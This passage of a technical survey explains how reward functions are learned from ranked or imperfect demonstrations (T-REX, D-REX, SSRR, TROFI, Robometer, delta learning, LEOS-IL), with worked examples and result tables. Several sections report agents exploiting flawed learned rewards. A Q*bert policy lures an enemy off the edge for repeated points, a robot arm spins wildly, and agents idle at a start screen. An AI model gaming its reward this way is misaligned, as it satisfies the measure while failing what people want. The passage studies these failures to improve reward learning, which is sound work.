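$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \hat J(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat J(\tau_i) + \exp \hat J(\tau_j)}$$

This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Training adjusts the network to make the given ranking as probable as possible, which means lowering the loss

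$$L = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)$$

A pair adds almost nothing to the loss if the network orders it correctly by a wide margin, but a lot if the network gets the order wrong by a wide margin.

Twelve demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes raw images as input, so T-REX compares snippets instead. It picks two trajectories at random, takes a snippet of the same length from each, and labels the one from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor player can play well for a minute, but the method can generate thousands of them without any further ranking by a person. For most of the video games in their tests, Brown and colleagues also made sure that the snippet from the better trajectory never started earlier than the other one. Otherwise, a snippet from the opening of a good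 game might be labeled better than one from late in a bad game.

In the last step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward, without further human input or access to the true reward.

### A worked example

Suppose a person watches three runs of a delivery robot and ranks them. The robot delivers 1 parcel and has 3 collisions in the worst run, 2 parcels and 2 collisions in the middle run, and 4 parcels and 1 collision in the best. A reward with a weight of 1 on parcels and −1 on collisions gives returns of −2, 0 and 3. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two runs' returns to calculate the probability that one is ranked above the other.

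| Pair | Difference in return | Probability of the correct order | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) below (2, 2) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| (2, 2) below (4, 1) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| (1, 3) below (4, 1) | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The total loss is 0.18. With both weights at zero, every probability would be 0.5 and the loss 2.08.

Training gets from one to the other in small steps. Each pair moves the weights in the direction of the better run's feature counts minus the worse run's, in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong order. Starting from zero, that probability is one half for all three pairs, so the first step has the direction

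$$\tfrac12\big[(1,-1) + (2,-1) + (3,-2)\big] = (3, -2)$$

The weight on parcels rises and the weight on collisions falls.

A run that nobody demonstrated, with 8 parcels and no collisions, would have a return of 8 under the weights (1, −1). The best demonstration's return is only 3, so reinforcement learning will steer the robot towards runs like the undemonstrated one.

However, the ranking does not determine the weights. A reward that counts only parcels gives the three runs 1, 2 and 4, and a reward that counts only collisions gives them −3, −2 and −1. Both reproduce the ranking and score (8, 0) above every demonstration. But if a robot rushes and delivers 8 parcels with 5 collisions, the parcels-only reward places this run far above the best demonstration, the collisions-only reward places it below the worst, and the original weights make it equal to the best. Fewer collisions went with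 more parcels in all three demonstrations, and the rewards rank runs differently only where that pattern breaks. If every demonstration had involved the same number of collisions, the ranking would have contained no evidence about how to weight them. Theorems on extrapolation specify which demonstrations rule out such differences.

The size of the weights is not informative either. Doubling them to (2, −2) leaves the order unchanged and cuts the loss to 0.02, so if the ranking has no contradictions, the weights keep growing in magnitude as long as training continues. Brown and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards before reinforcement learning.

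### Better than the best demonstration

The first tests, in 2019, used three simulated robots whose task was to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning program that Brown and colleagues saved at intervals while it was still improving. They ranked the demonstrations by true reward.

Trained on the nine worst trajectories of Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX learned to travel 15.1 units. The best of those demonstrations covered 3.7, and a policy trained on the true reward covered 15.9. With HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, T-REX covered 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration, though 199 was possible. The worst HalfCheetah demonstrations showed it crawling, and T-REX learned to crawl faster rather than run, although running would have served the same goal better. With Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned reward tracked the true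 one less closely, and T-REX covered only 7.3 units when the best demonstration covered 54.6.

Brown and colleagues made 12 demonstrations of each of eight Atari games in the same way. They hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network could not use them as a direct measure of how well the player was doing. The table gives the results with true rankings, then those from a later test in which paid crowd workers ranked the same demonstrations. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 games for the best of three training runs.

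| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 79.6% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

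With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games but scored zero in the eighth, Hero. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the game's complexity, because the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. Two imitation methods did far worse overall. One never reached the average score of the demonstrations, and the other reached it only in Space Invaders.

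### Novice players and unreliable rankings

A half-trained program's mistakes may be more orderly than a person's, so Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players from a public dataset, choosing 12 for each of five games and ranking them by score. T-REX beat the best novice at Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice at Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms. Pac-Man, where it scored less than half as much. Both are maze games with several objectives to balance, as is Hero.

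People also make mistakes when they rank. To measure how much this matters, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring trajectories in the Hopper ranking and found that T-REX coped well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. (The order in which a learner produced its attempts can also stand in for a ranking.)

Crowd workers watched two demonstrations side by side, with a short description of the game's goal, and chose the better one. Six workers judged each pair, and their majority vote was between 63% and 88% accurate in seven games and 58.6% accurate in Enduro, not much better than guessing. Trained on these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

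Label accuracy does not predict which five games these were. Performance on Beam Rider was good even though more than a third of the labels were wrong, while the score on Pong fell from −2 to −13 with four in five labels correct. One likely reason is that scattered mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, whereas mistakes that all favour the same irrelevant feature teach the network to reward it.

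### When the reward follows the wrong feature

This can happen even with a perfect ranking, as it did in Pong. The T-REX policy for Pong counts as one of the seven successes because it lost by 2 points on average, while the best demonstration lost by 6. But the learned reward favoured long, close games. Every demonstrator was losing, and the better ones probably held out longer, so game length would have been a good guide to rank. Length is no longer a good guide once a player is good enough to win quickly.

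In Q*bert, by contrast, T-REX's policy scored 32,346, but Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the true score poorly on better play than the demonstrations contained. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, pursued by a snake called Coily. The policy found a repeatable way to lure Coily over the edge, which earns points every time and which no demonstration had shown. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the network had inferred the goal of the game.

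Tien, He and colleagues systematically studied causal confusion, which means relying on a feature that merely accompanies what the person cares about, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they trained a reward network with the Bradley-Terry loss on 52,326 correct comparisons and gave it all the information it needed to infer the true reward.

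| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failure came from the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning step. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward earned a return of 45 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned only 3. The first policy folded the arm up and spun it as fast as it could. In the training data, high speed had gone with high reward slightly more often than not. The spinning arm reached speeds far beyond any in that data, so a small error in one weight dominated the learned reward.

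In the feeding task, the misleading feature was relevant to the correct reward. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the patient's mouth, with negative values behind it. The correct reward is highest at $d = 0$. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where $d$ is positive, so a reward of $-d$ ranked them just as well. Under that reward, a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth scores higher than a spoon in it, so the robot moved the food past the patient's face and behind the head.

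Removing irrelevant features from the network's input helped greatly in the reaching task but could not help here, since the network needs to know where the spoon is. When Tien and colleagues simulated people who make noisy choices, accuracy on new comparisons stayed high while the policies got worse. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. Testing on more comparisons of the same kind can't detect the error, because the feature the network wrongly relies on predicts those comparisons too.

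The learner may also lack information that the person uses to rank the demonstrations. In another feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the position of the food from the reward network, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food's position, so the robot had enough information to do the task but could not learn from the rankings that the food mattered.

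Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy close to behaviour that the training data covers by penalising departures from it, but performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. They think it is more promising to ask people for new comparisons during learning, so that someone sees the spinning arm and ranks it last.

Choosing comparisons carefully can help even without new behaviour. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small gridworld tasks with deliberate false clues. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but a learner that rewards calm water will reward stopping anywhere.

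Their method picks the trajectory whose rank would be most informative about the reward, then uses a few questions to place that trajectory in a single ordered list. Its position implies a comparison with every other trajectory on the list. In a task with a lava barrier, the method's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning with the same number of questions, mainly because fewer runs settled on the false clue. The evidence is modest because each task had only five runs and some differences reached only the 10% significance level. The method may also be sensitive to mistaken answers, since one misplaced trajectory produces many wrong comparisons.

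### Ranking a small part of a large dataset

T-REX's reinforcement learning step requires trying out new behaviour, which is slow or risky outside a simulator. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *TROFI*, with video game studios in mind. These studios own large collections of recorded play by people of very different skill, but have no reward function. TROFI uses T-REX to learn a reward from a ranked sample of the recordings, then labels every step in the collection with that reward. It then trains a policy on the labelled data alone, using an algorithm that favours high-value actions and penalises departures from the recorded ones.

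On 12 standard datasets from simulated walking and running robots, TROFI performed about as well as the same algorithm with the true reward, and sometimes better. The published scores use whichever sample size worked best for each dataset, which slightly inflates them. When a fixed 5% of the trajectories are ranked, which is only ten trajectories in one dataset, the scores total 963, compared with 960 when all the trajectories are ranked, 992 with the true reward and 583 for direct imitation.

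Surprisingly, training on a learned reward sometimes works better than training on the true one. Sestini and colleagues found that in those cases the algorithm predicted future returns more accurately under the learned reward. When they rescaled the true reward to resemble the learned one, it worked better too. The learned reward helped because it was easier to learn from, not because it described the goal more accurately.

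All the rankings came from the true reward. To simulate human error, Sestini and colleagues moved 20% of the trajectories to random positions in the ranking. The score fell only from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in a 3D city game. The HalfCheetah result is more convincing, because in the city game direct imitation also scored 33.8 and a meaningless constant reward scored 33.1, so the ranking could make little difference. On a set of difficult robot-hand tasks, TROFI did much worse than imitation, but so did the same algorithm with the true reward.

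### One reward model for many tasks

T-REX and TROFI learn a new reward for every task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained a single model to reward robots on many tasks, given a written instruction and a video of the attempt. The training data contains more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, and includes many failures.

Successful demonstrations are easy to label. Robometer treats progress as rising evenly from 0 to 1, so that the sixth of eight frames has a value of 0.75. This makes no sense for a failed attempt, in which a robot may get most of the way and then drop the object. For failures without progress labels, Robometer therefore uses only comparisons, which require no estimate of how far the attempt got. It trains on three kinds:

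- a successful attempt against a failed or less complete attempt at the same task;
- an attempt at the task in the instruction against an attempt at some other task, whose progress counts as zero;
- a normal video against a version in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Every clip in a Robometer comparison has eight frames, so the model can't judge quality by length the way T-REX did in Pong. T-REX picks the better clip by summing the rewards in each, so the comparisons shape the rewards directly. Robometer uses separate network outputs to estimate progress and pick the better clip, and the comparisons influence the reward through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

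Liang and colleagues tested what the comparisons add, using recordings from places and camera angles the model had not seen. They scored how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect order).

| Training signal | Agreement with the correct order | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
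| Progress labels and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions did almost equally well at recognising steady progress in successful videos, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95, so a test that used only successes would not have shown the difference between them. In one example, the full model's estimate rises as a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops sharply when the marker falls. The robot gets credit for approaching the holder, but the failed attempt doesn't count as a success, which is what the near-miss problem requires.

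Practising with Robometer's rewards also raised a policy's success rate on a real robot arm from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. Rewards from an earlier model, RoboReward, which often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, raised it to 55%. Robometer can't measure how firmly a gripper is holding something, however, and it may miss types of failure that are rare in its training data. It also scores attempts only against the goal stated in the instruction and does not infer an unstated one.

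Later work has started to separate progress from the chance of eventual success. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot pushing a misaligned plug towards a socket. The plug gets closer but also becomes more likely to jam, so the robot should pull back and realign it. FIERCE keeps Robometer's progress labels and comparisons and adds a prediction of whether the next actions will end in failure. It scores 0.66 at ranking attempts, barely above Robometer's 0.64. The paper compares the resulting robot policies using only one training run per task and condition, so it can't show how much the added prediction reliably helps.

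### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a much larger scale with language models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they propose that a model can improve by learning the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what it already produces. They used direct preference optimisation, which applies a Bradley-Terry loss directly to the language model instead of first training a separate reward network.

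Their simplest experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. The starting model averaged 5.9 headings. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, while training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. The direction of the difference therefore drove the change. The result also shows that extrapolation can overshoot, since someone who preferred three headings to two would probably not want 81.

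In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues tried to improve Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, they took one answer from a 3-billion-parameter model and another from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. These choices matched the ratings of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, 80.5% of the time.

| Model or training data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
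|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | 45.8 |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 57.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT before preference training | 57.2 |
| after training on the 3-billion over 1.5-billion pairs | 63.4 |
| after training on the original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The original data used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. Even training on pairs of answers from models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters raised the average to 59.3, although the better of those two models scored 11 points below the model being trained.

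Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in a simple case, in which a student learns to sort points into two classes. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. At first, this improves the student if

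$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's own error. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however poor both are. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side comes to about 0.10.

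The proof then uses the fact that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so $e$ is near zero if the teachers' errors are random. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve this student. In real models, the errors may not be random. If the better answers also tend to be longer, and the student already writes too much, $e$ is positive and training can reinforce the fault. This is another case of causal confusion, in which the misleading feature matches a weakness the student already has.

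In the language model experiments, a wider quality gap between the two answers led to more improvement until the gap reached about half a point on a five-point scale, when the gains levelled off. Two sets of pairs made the student worse. Their preferred answers came from a model with 72 billion parameters and their rejected answers from a model with 32 or 14 billion, so even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own. Training on these pairs made the student less likely to produce either answer, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it taught the student to avoid good behaviour as well as slightly worse behaviour.

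## Producing rankings without a human judge

Geng and colleagues avoided human comparisons by assuming that the larger of two language models gives the better answer. Recorded behaviour rarely comes with such a sign of quality, so researchers have ranked attempts in other ways. Some make a demonstrator's behaviour worse on purpose, while others use the order in which a learner made its attempts or estimate how skilled each demonstrator is. These methods replace a person's judgement with an assumption about how behaviour goes wrong, and if that assumption is false, the ranking can be backwards.

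### Adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator

In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduce Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which has four steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the unranked demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At level $\eta$, each action is random with probability $\eta$, and otherwise it is the clone's own choice.
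3. Label every run as better than every run with more noise. Runs at the same level count as equal.
4. Give these labels to T-REX, which learns a reward, and train a new policy on that reward.

Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs a record of the demonstrator's actions, but it can produce a hundred ranked runs from a single demonstration. The learned reward penalises collisions if they become more common as noise increases, and is unaffected by anything equally common at every noise level.

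D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the clone worse. Brown and colleagues support the second assumption with a calculation. Suppose that each state has $n$ possible actions, only one of which is best, and that the clone picks it with probability $q$. The chance of a mistake at noise level $\eta$ is then

$$m(\eta) = (1-q)(1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

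With four actions and $q = 0.6$, the chance of a mistake at each step rises from 0.40 without noise to 0.75 when every action is random. The calculation treats each step as independent and leaves out how serious each mistake is.

The experiments used one demonstration for each of two simulated robots and ten for each of seven Atari games, all produced by partly trained reinforcement learning programs. The D-REX scores below are averages over 20 runs for the best of three training attempts. The last column comes from a control experiment in which the player earned one point of reward for every step it survived.

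| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 1 |
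| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 426 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. But the survival reward, which contains no information from the demonstrations, also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that the noise revealed something about the goal, because a player can survive indefinitely in those games without scoring.

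The Atari rankings also included some human judgement. Without it, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the trained agent sometimes remained at the start screen, collecting that reward. Brown and colleagues therefore added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. They acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

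### Measuring how much damage the noise does

D-REX uses noise levels only to put runs in order. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this discards useful information. Take three runs with increasing noise and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The part of the T-REX loss that depends on the middle run is

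$$-\log\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} - \log\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

For fixed $r_1$ and $r_3$, this is smallest when $r_2$ lies halfway between them. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same middle return as levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, although a run with 1% noise should be almost as good as one with none. The proof lets the returns take any values, but a real reward network calculates them from the states in each run. Runs with nearly the same states will get similar returns, so the distortion is probably milder in practice.

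To see what noise really does, Chen and colleagues trained policies fully in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, then added noise. Performance followed an S-shaped curve,

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta - x_0))} + y_0$$

where $c$ sets the height of the curve, $y_0$ its offset, $x_0$ the position of its midpoint and $k$ its steepness and direction. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for the even spacing that D-REX implies. These were fully trained policies, however, and the method has to work with poor ones.

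Chen and colleagues' method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), first uses adversarial IRL, which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a reward to distinguish the policy's behaviour from them. SSRR runs this policy at different noise levels, scores the runs with the initial reward and fits the S-shaped curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward network so that each run's return matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. Because the initial reward is unreliable on behaviour unlike the policy's own, Chen and colleagues also add noise during its training, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL.

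They compared SSRR and D-REX on the same sets of noisy runs. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards.

| Robot | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR, cloned runs | D-REX, cloned runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

For Hopper, the source of the runs mattered far more than the curve. Both methods did well with Noisy-AIRL, but neither learned anything useful from cloned runs. For Ant, only SSRR with Noisy-AIRL gave a high correlation.

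Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the average return of the demonstrations, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards best matched the true one, which is only possible with access to the true reward.

They also taught a robot arm a topspin table tennis stroke from five weak demonstrations. The robot returned the ball over the net in 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for a policy trained with adversarial IRL alone. Its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations, and the ball's downward acceleration, which increases with topspin, was 14% greater.

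A year later, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, criticised their own use of noise. A random action may do great damage at a critical moment and none at another, so two runs with the same noise level can differ widely in quality. Noise also produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. Their newer method degrades behaviour systematically, and its rewards matched the true ones at least as well as those of an existing method.

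### Using the order of attempts

Grollman and Billard succeeded by searching near a person's last failed attempt, which suggests that people's later attempts are often better. In their T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues tested whether the order of attempts is enough to learn a reward. They ranked the demonstrations from their robot tests by when the learning program had made them instead of by true reward. The table shows how far each robot travelled.

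| Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
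| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking the demonstrations by time order beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets, as did using the true ranking. Time order gave a better result than the true ranking in four sets. But the demonstrator was a program whose training steadily pushed it towards the true reward, and people don't always improve so reliably.

A learner's changes can also reveal a reward directly, without a ranking. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, study an observer who watches an agent that is still improving. They model the agent's learning as entropy-regularised policy iteration. At each round $k$, the agent estimates $Q_k(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing with its current policy $\pi_k$, including a bonus for randomness. It then adopts a new policy:

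$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q_k(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

This is the noisy-rationality formula with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. Working backwards from it gives the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_{k+1}(\cdot \mid s')\big)\Big] + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')]$$

The first term is larger for actions that the new policy favours. The KL in the second term measures how much the policy changed in the next state, $s'$. This term is needed because the agent judged each action by what it would have done next under the old policy. The terms in $f$ depend only on the states and do not affect which policy is best. An observer who knows both policies and $\alpha$ can therefore recover a useful reward even if both policies are poor. In tests with agents using various learning algorithms, Jacq and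 colleagues found that the observer could outperform the agent it had watched.

Later methods use different models of learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward that best explains the updates to the agent's policy. Suppose a tennis player uses a drop shot in one rally out of ten one week and three out of ten the next. The shot is still uncommon, but the increase suggests that it has been working. The method assumes that the observer knows the parameters of the agent's policy at every stage, which nobody can obtain from a person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) estimates the policy from states and actions alone, but assumes that the agent's learning rate is small and that the observer knows it.

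The observer learns less under weaker assumptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a learner whose average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can predict the best action simply by naming the one the learner took last, but no method can recover the full reward from every such learner. For example, if a film viewer settles on watching only thrillers, the observer can't tell how much more the viewer likes thrillers than comedies.

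A viewer whose choices become noisily rational still watches some films outside their favorite genre, and the proportions show how much more they value one genre than another. If such a viewer watches 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, and $\beta = 1$, thrillers are worth $\log 2 = 0.69$ more than comedies, and comedies are worth $\log 3 = 1.10$ more than documentaries. The viewer's early experiments distort these figures, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method approaches zero if the observer knows $\beta$.

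### Estimating the skill of each demonstrator

Large collections of demonstrations often come from many people of different ability. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use these differences to work out which actions are good. Their method, LEOS-IL, treats every demonstrator as a mixture of the same two policies, one optimal and one flawed. A demonstrator's expertise is the share of their steps that comes from the optimal policy. The method starts with no information about anyone's expertise or which steps are good.

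Suppose that Ana and Ben each contribute the same number of steps, and that 80% of Ana's and 20% of Ben's are good. If a particular step is good with probability $f$, the probability that it came from Ana is

$$P(\text{Ana}) = 0.8f + 0.2(1-f)$$

The data includes who made each step, so a program can learn to guess this. If it gives a step a 65% chance of being Ana's, then $f$ is 0.75. If Ana and Ben were equally skilled, every step would be equally likely to be either's, and the method would learn nothing.

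LEOS-IL begins with a random guess at each person's expertise and uses these guesses to score every step. It then updates each person's estimated expertise to the share of their steps that score above 0.5, and repeats. If everyone ends up with nearly the same estimate, it starts again with new guesses.

The data don't determine which group of steps is the good one. If Ben were the expert, the same 65% would give $f = 0.25$, and the model would fit equally well. Pan and colleagues therefore have an expert check five steps, and they reverse all the labels if most of the five are wrong. The method still needs a human judge, though checking one step worked about as well as checking five.

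The scores then serve as a reward for training a new policy. During training, LEOS-IL keeps updating the scoring model with the policy's own behaviour, which it treats as flawed, and reselects the highest-scoring human steps.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with six artificial demonstrators that mixed the actions of a fully trained program with those of an early version. Expertise ranged from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in the other. The table compares the method's average returns with those of the best competing method and of an imitation method that received only the good steps.

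| Robot and expertise | LEOS-IL | Best competing method | Imitation of good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 10–90% | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, 10–90% | 8,751 | 4,336 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, 10–90% | 305 | 116 | 294 |
| Walker2d, 10–90% | 3,959 | 1,187 | 3,703 |
| Ant, 5–15% | 5,932 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, 5–15% | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, 5–15% | 195 | 49 | 244 |
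| Walker2d, 5–15% | 2,962 | 1,140 | 3,533 |

In the wide-range test, the estimates of expertise were almost exact. In the low-expertise test, they were too high by 3 to 13 percentage points on average but still put all six demonstrators in the right order.

These results depend on favourable conditions. LEOS-IL requires a setting for the share of steps to treat as good, and Pan and colleagues used the true average. When they set it to 20% instead of the correct 10% for Ant, the return fell from 5,932 to 1,757. The method also assumes that the data contains optimal behaviour, and it never outperformed the fully trained program that supplied the good steps. It finds the best behaviour in a mixture, while D-REX and T-REX are designed to improve on the best behaviour in their data.

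### When the order comes out wrong

Pan and colleagues object that adding noise may not make a policy steadily worse in complex tasks. They did not test D-REX, but its experiments include an example. In Breakout, the player has to launch a new ball after losing one, and a clone that never acts at random may fail to do so and get stuck. Even the best-ranked Atari runs in D-REX therefore had 2% noise. A little noise improved the clone, so ranking noise-free runs first would have been wrong.

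Noise also improves a demonstrator who is worse than random. In the formula for D-REX, the chance of a mistake rises with noise only if $q$ is greater than $1/n$, meaning that the clone picks the best action more often than chance. Someone who doesn't realise that a joystick is inverted might pick the best of four actions only 10% of the time. Adding noise then lowers the chance of a mistake from 0.90 to 0.75, so D-REX ranks the runs backwards and the learned reward favours steering the wrong way. If $q$ is exactly $1/n$, noise doesn't change the number of mistakes, so the ranking is arbitrary.

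Ranking attempts by time order fails when the demonstrator tires. Suppose someone throws a ball at a target five times and misses by 40, 25, 15, 30 and 50 centimetres. If the learner assumes that later throws are better, it gets six of the ten pairs wrong, far more than the 15% that T-REX tolerated in the Hopper test. The errors also share a cause, fatigue, so if the thrower's arm drops as they tire, the learner may conclude that a low arm is part of the goal. If the thrower then gives up and stands still, the learner ranks standing still highest because it came last.

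LEOS-IL doesn't use the order of attempts, but it assigns each demonstrator a single level of expertise. Treating a person's fresh and tired sessions as two demonstrators would fit that assumption better.

### When a workaround looks like the goal

Even a skilled, consistent and well-rested demonstrator can mislead the learner. Suppose the bridge to the market is closed, so the resident walks north to a ferry, crosses the river and walks back south. D-REX clones this route and adds noise. At intermediate noise levels, fewer runs reach the market than reach the ferry, because the market comes later in the route, after more chances to go astray.

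| Noise level | Share of runs that take the ferry | Share that reach the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Both shares fall as noise increases, so the ranking doesn't distinguish the goal, the market, from the ferry used to reach it. If the learner starts with all weights at zero and compares the average run at each noise level, its first training step gives the ferry a weight of 1.70 and the market 1.63. When the bridge reopens, the direct route to the market scores 1.63 and the ferry route scores 3.33, so a robot trained on this reward would keep taking the ferry.

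SSRR has the same problem. Its curve changes how much the reward drops at each noise level, but both features still decline together. Its initial reward also comes from a method that favours whatever the demonstrator did, including the detour.

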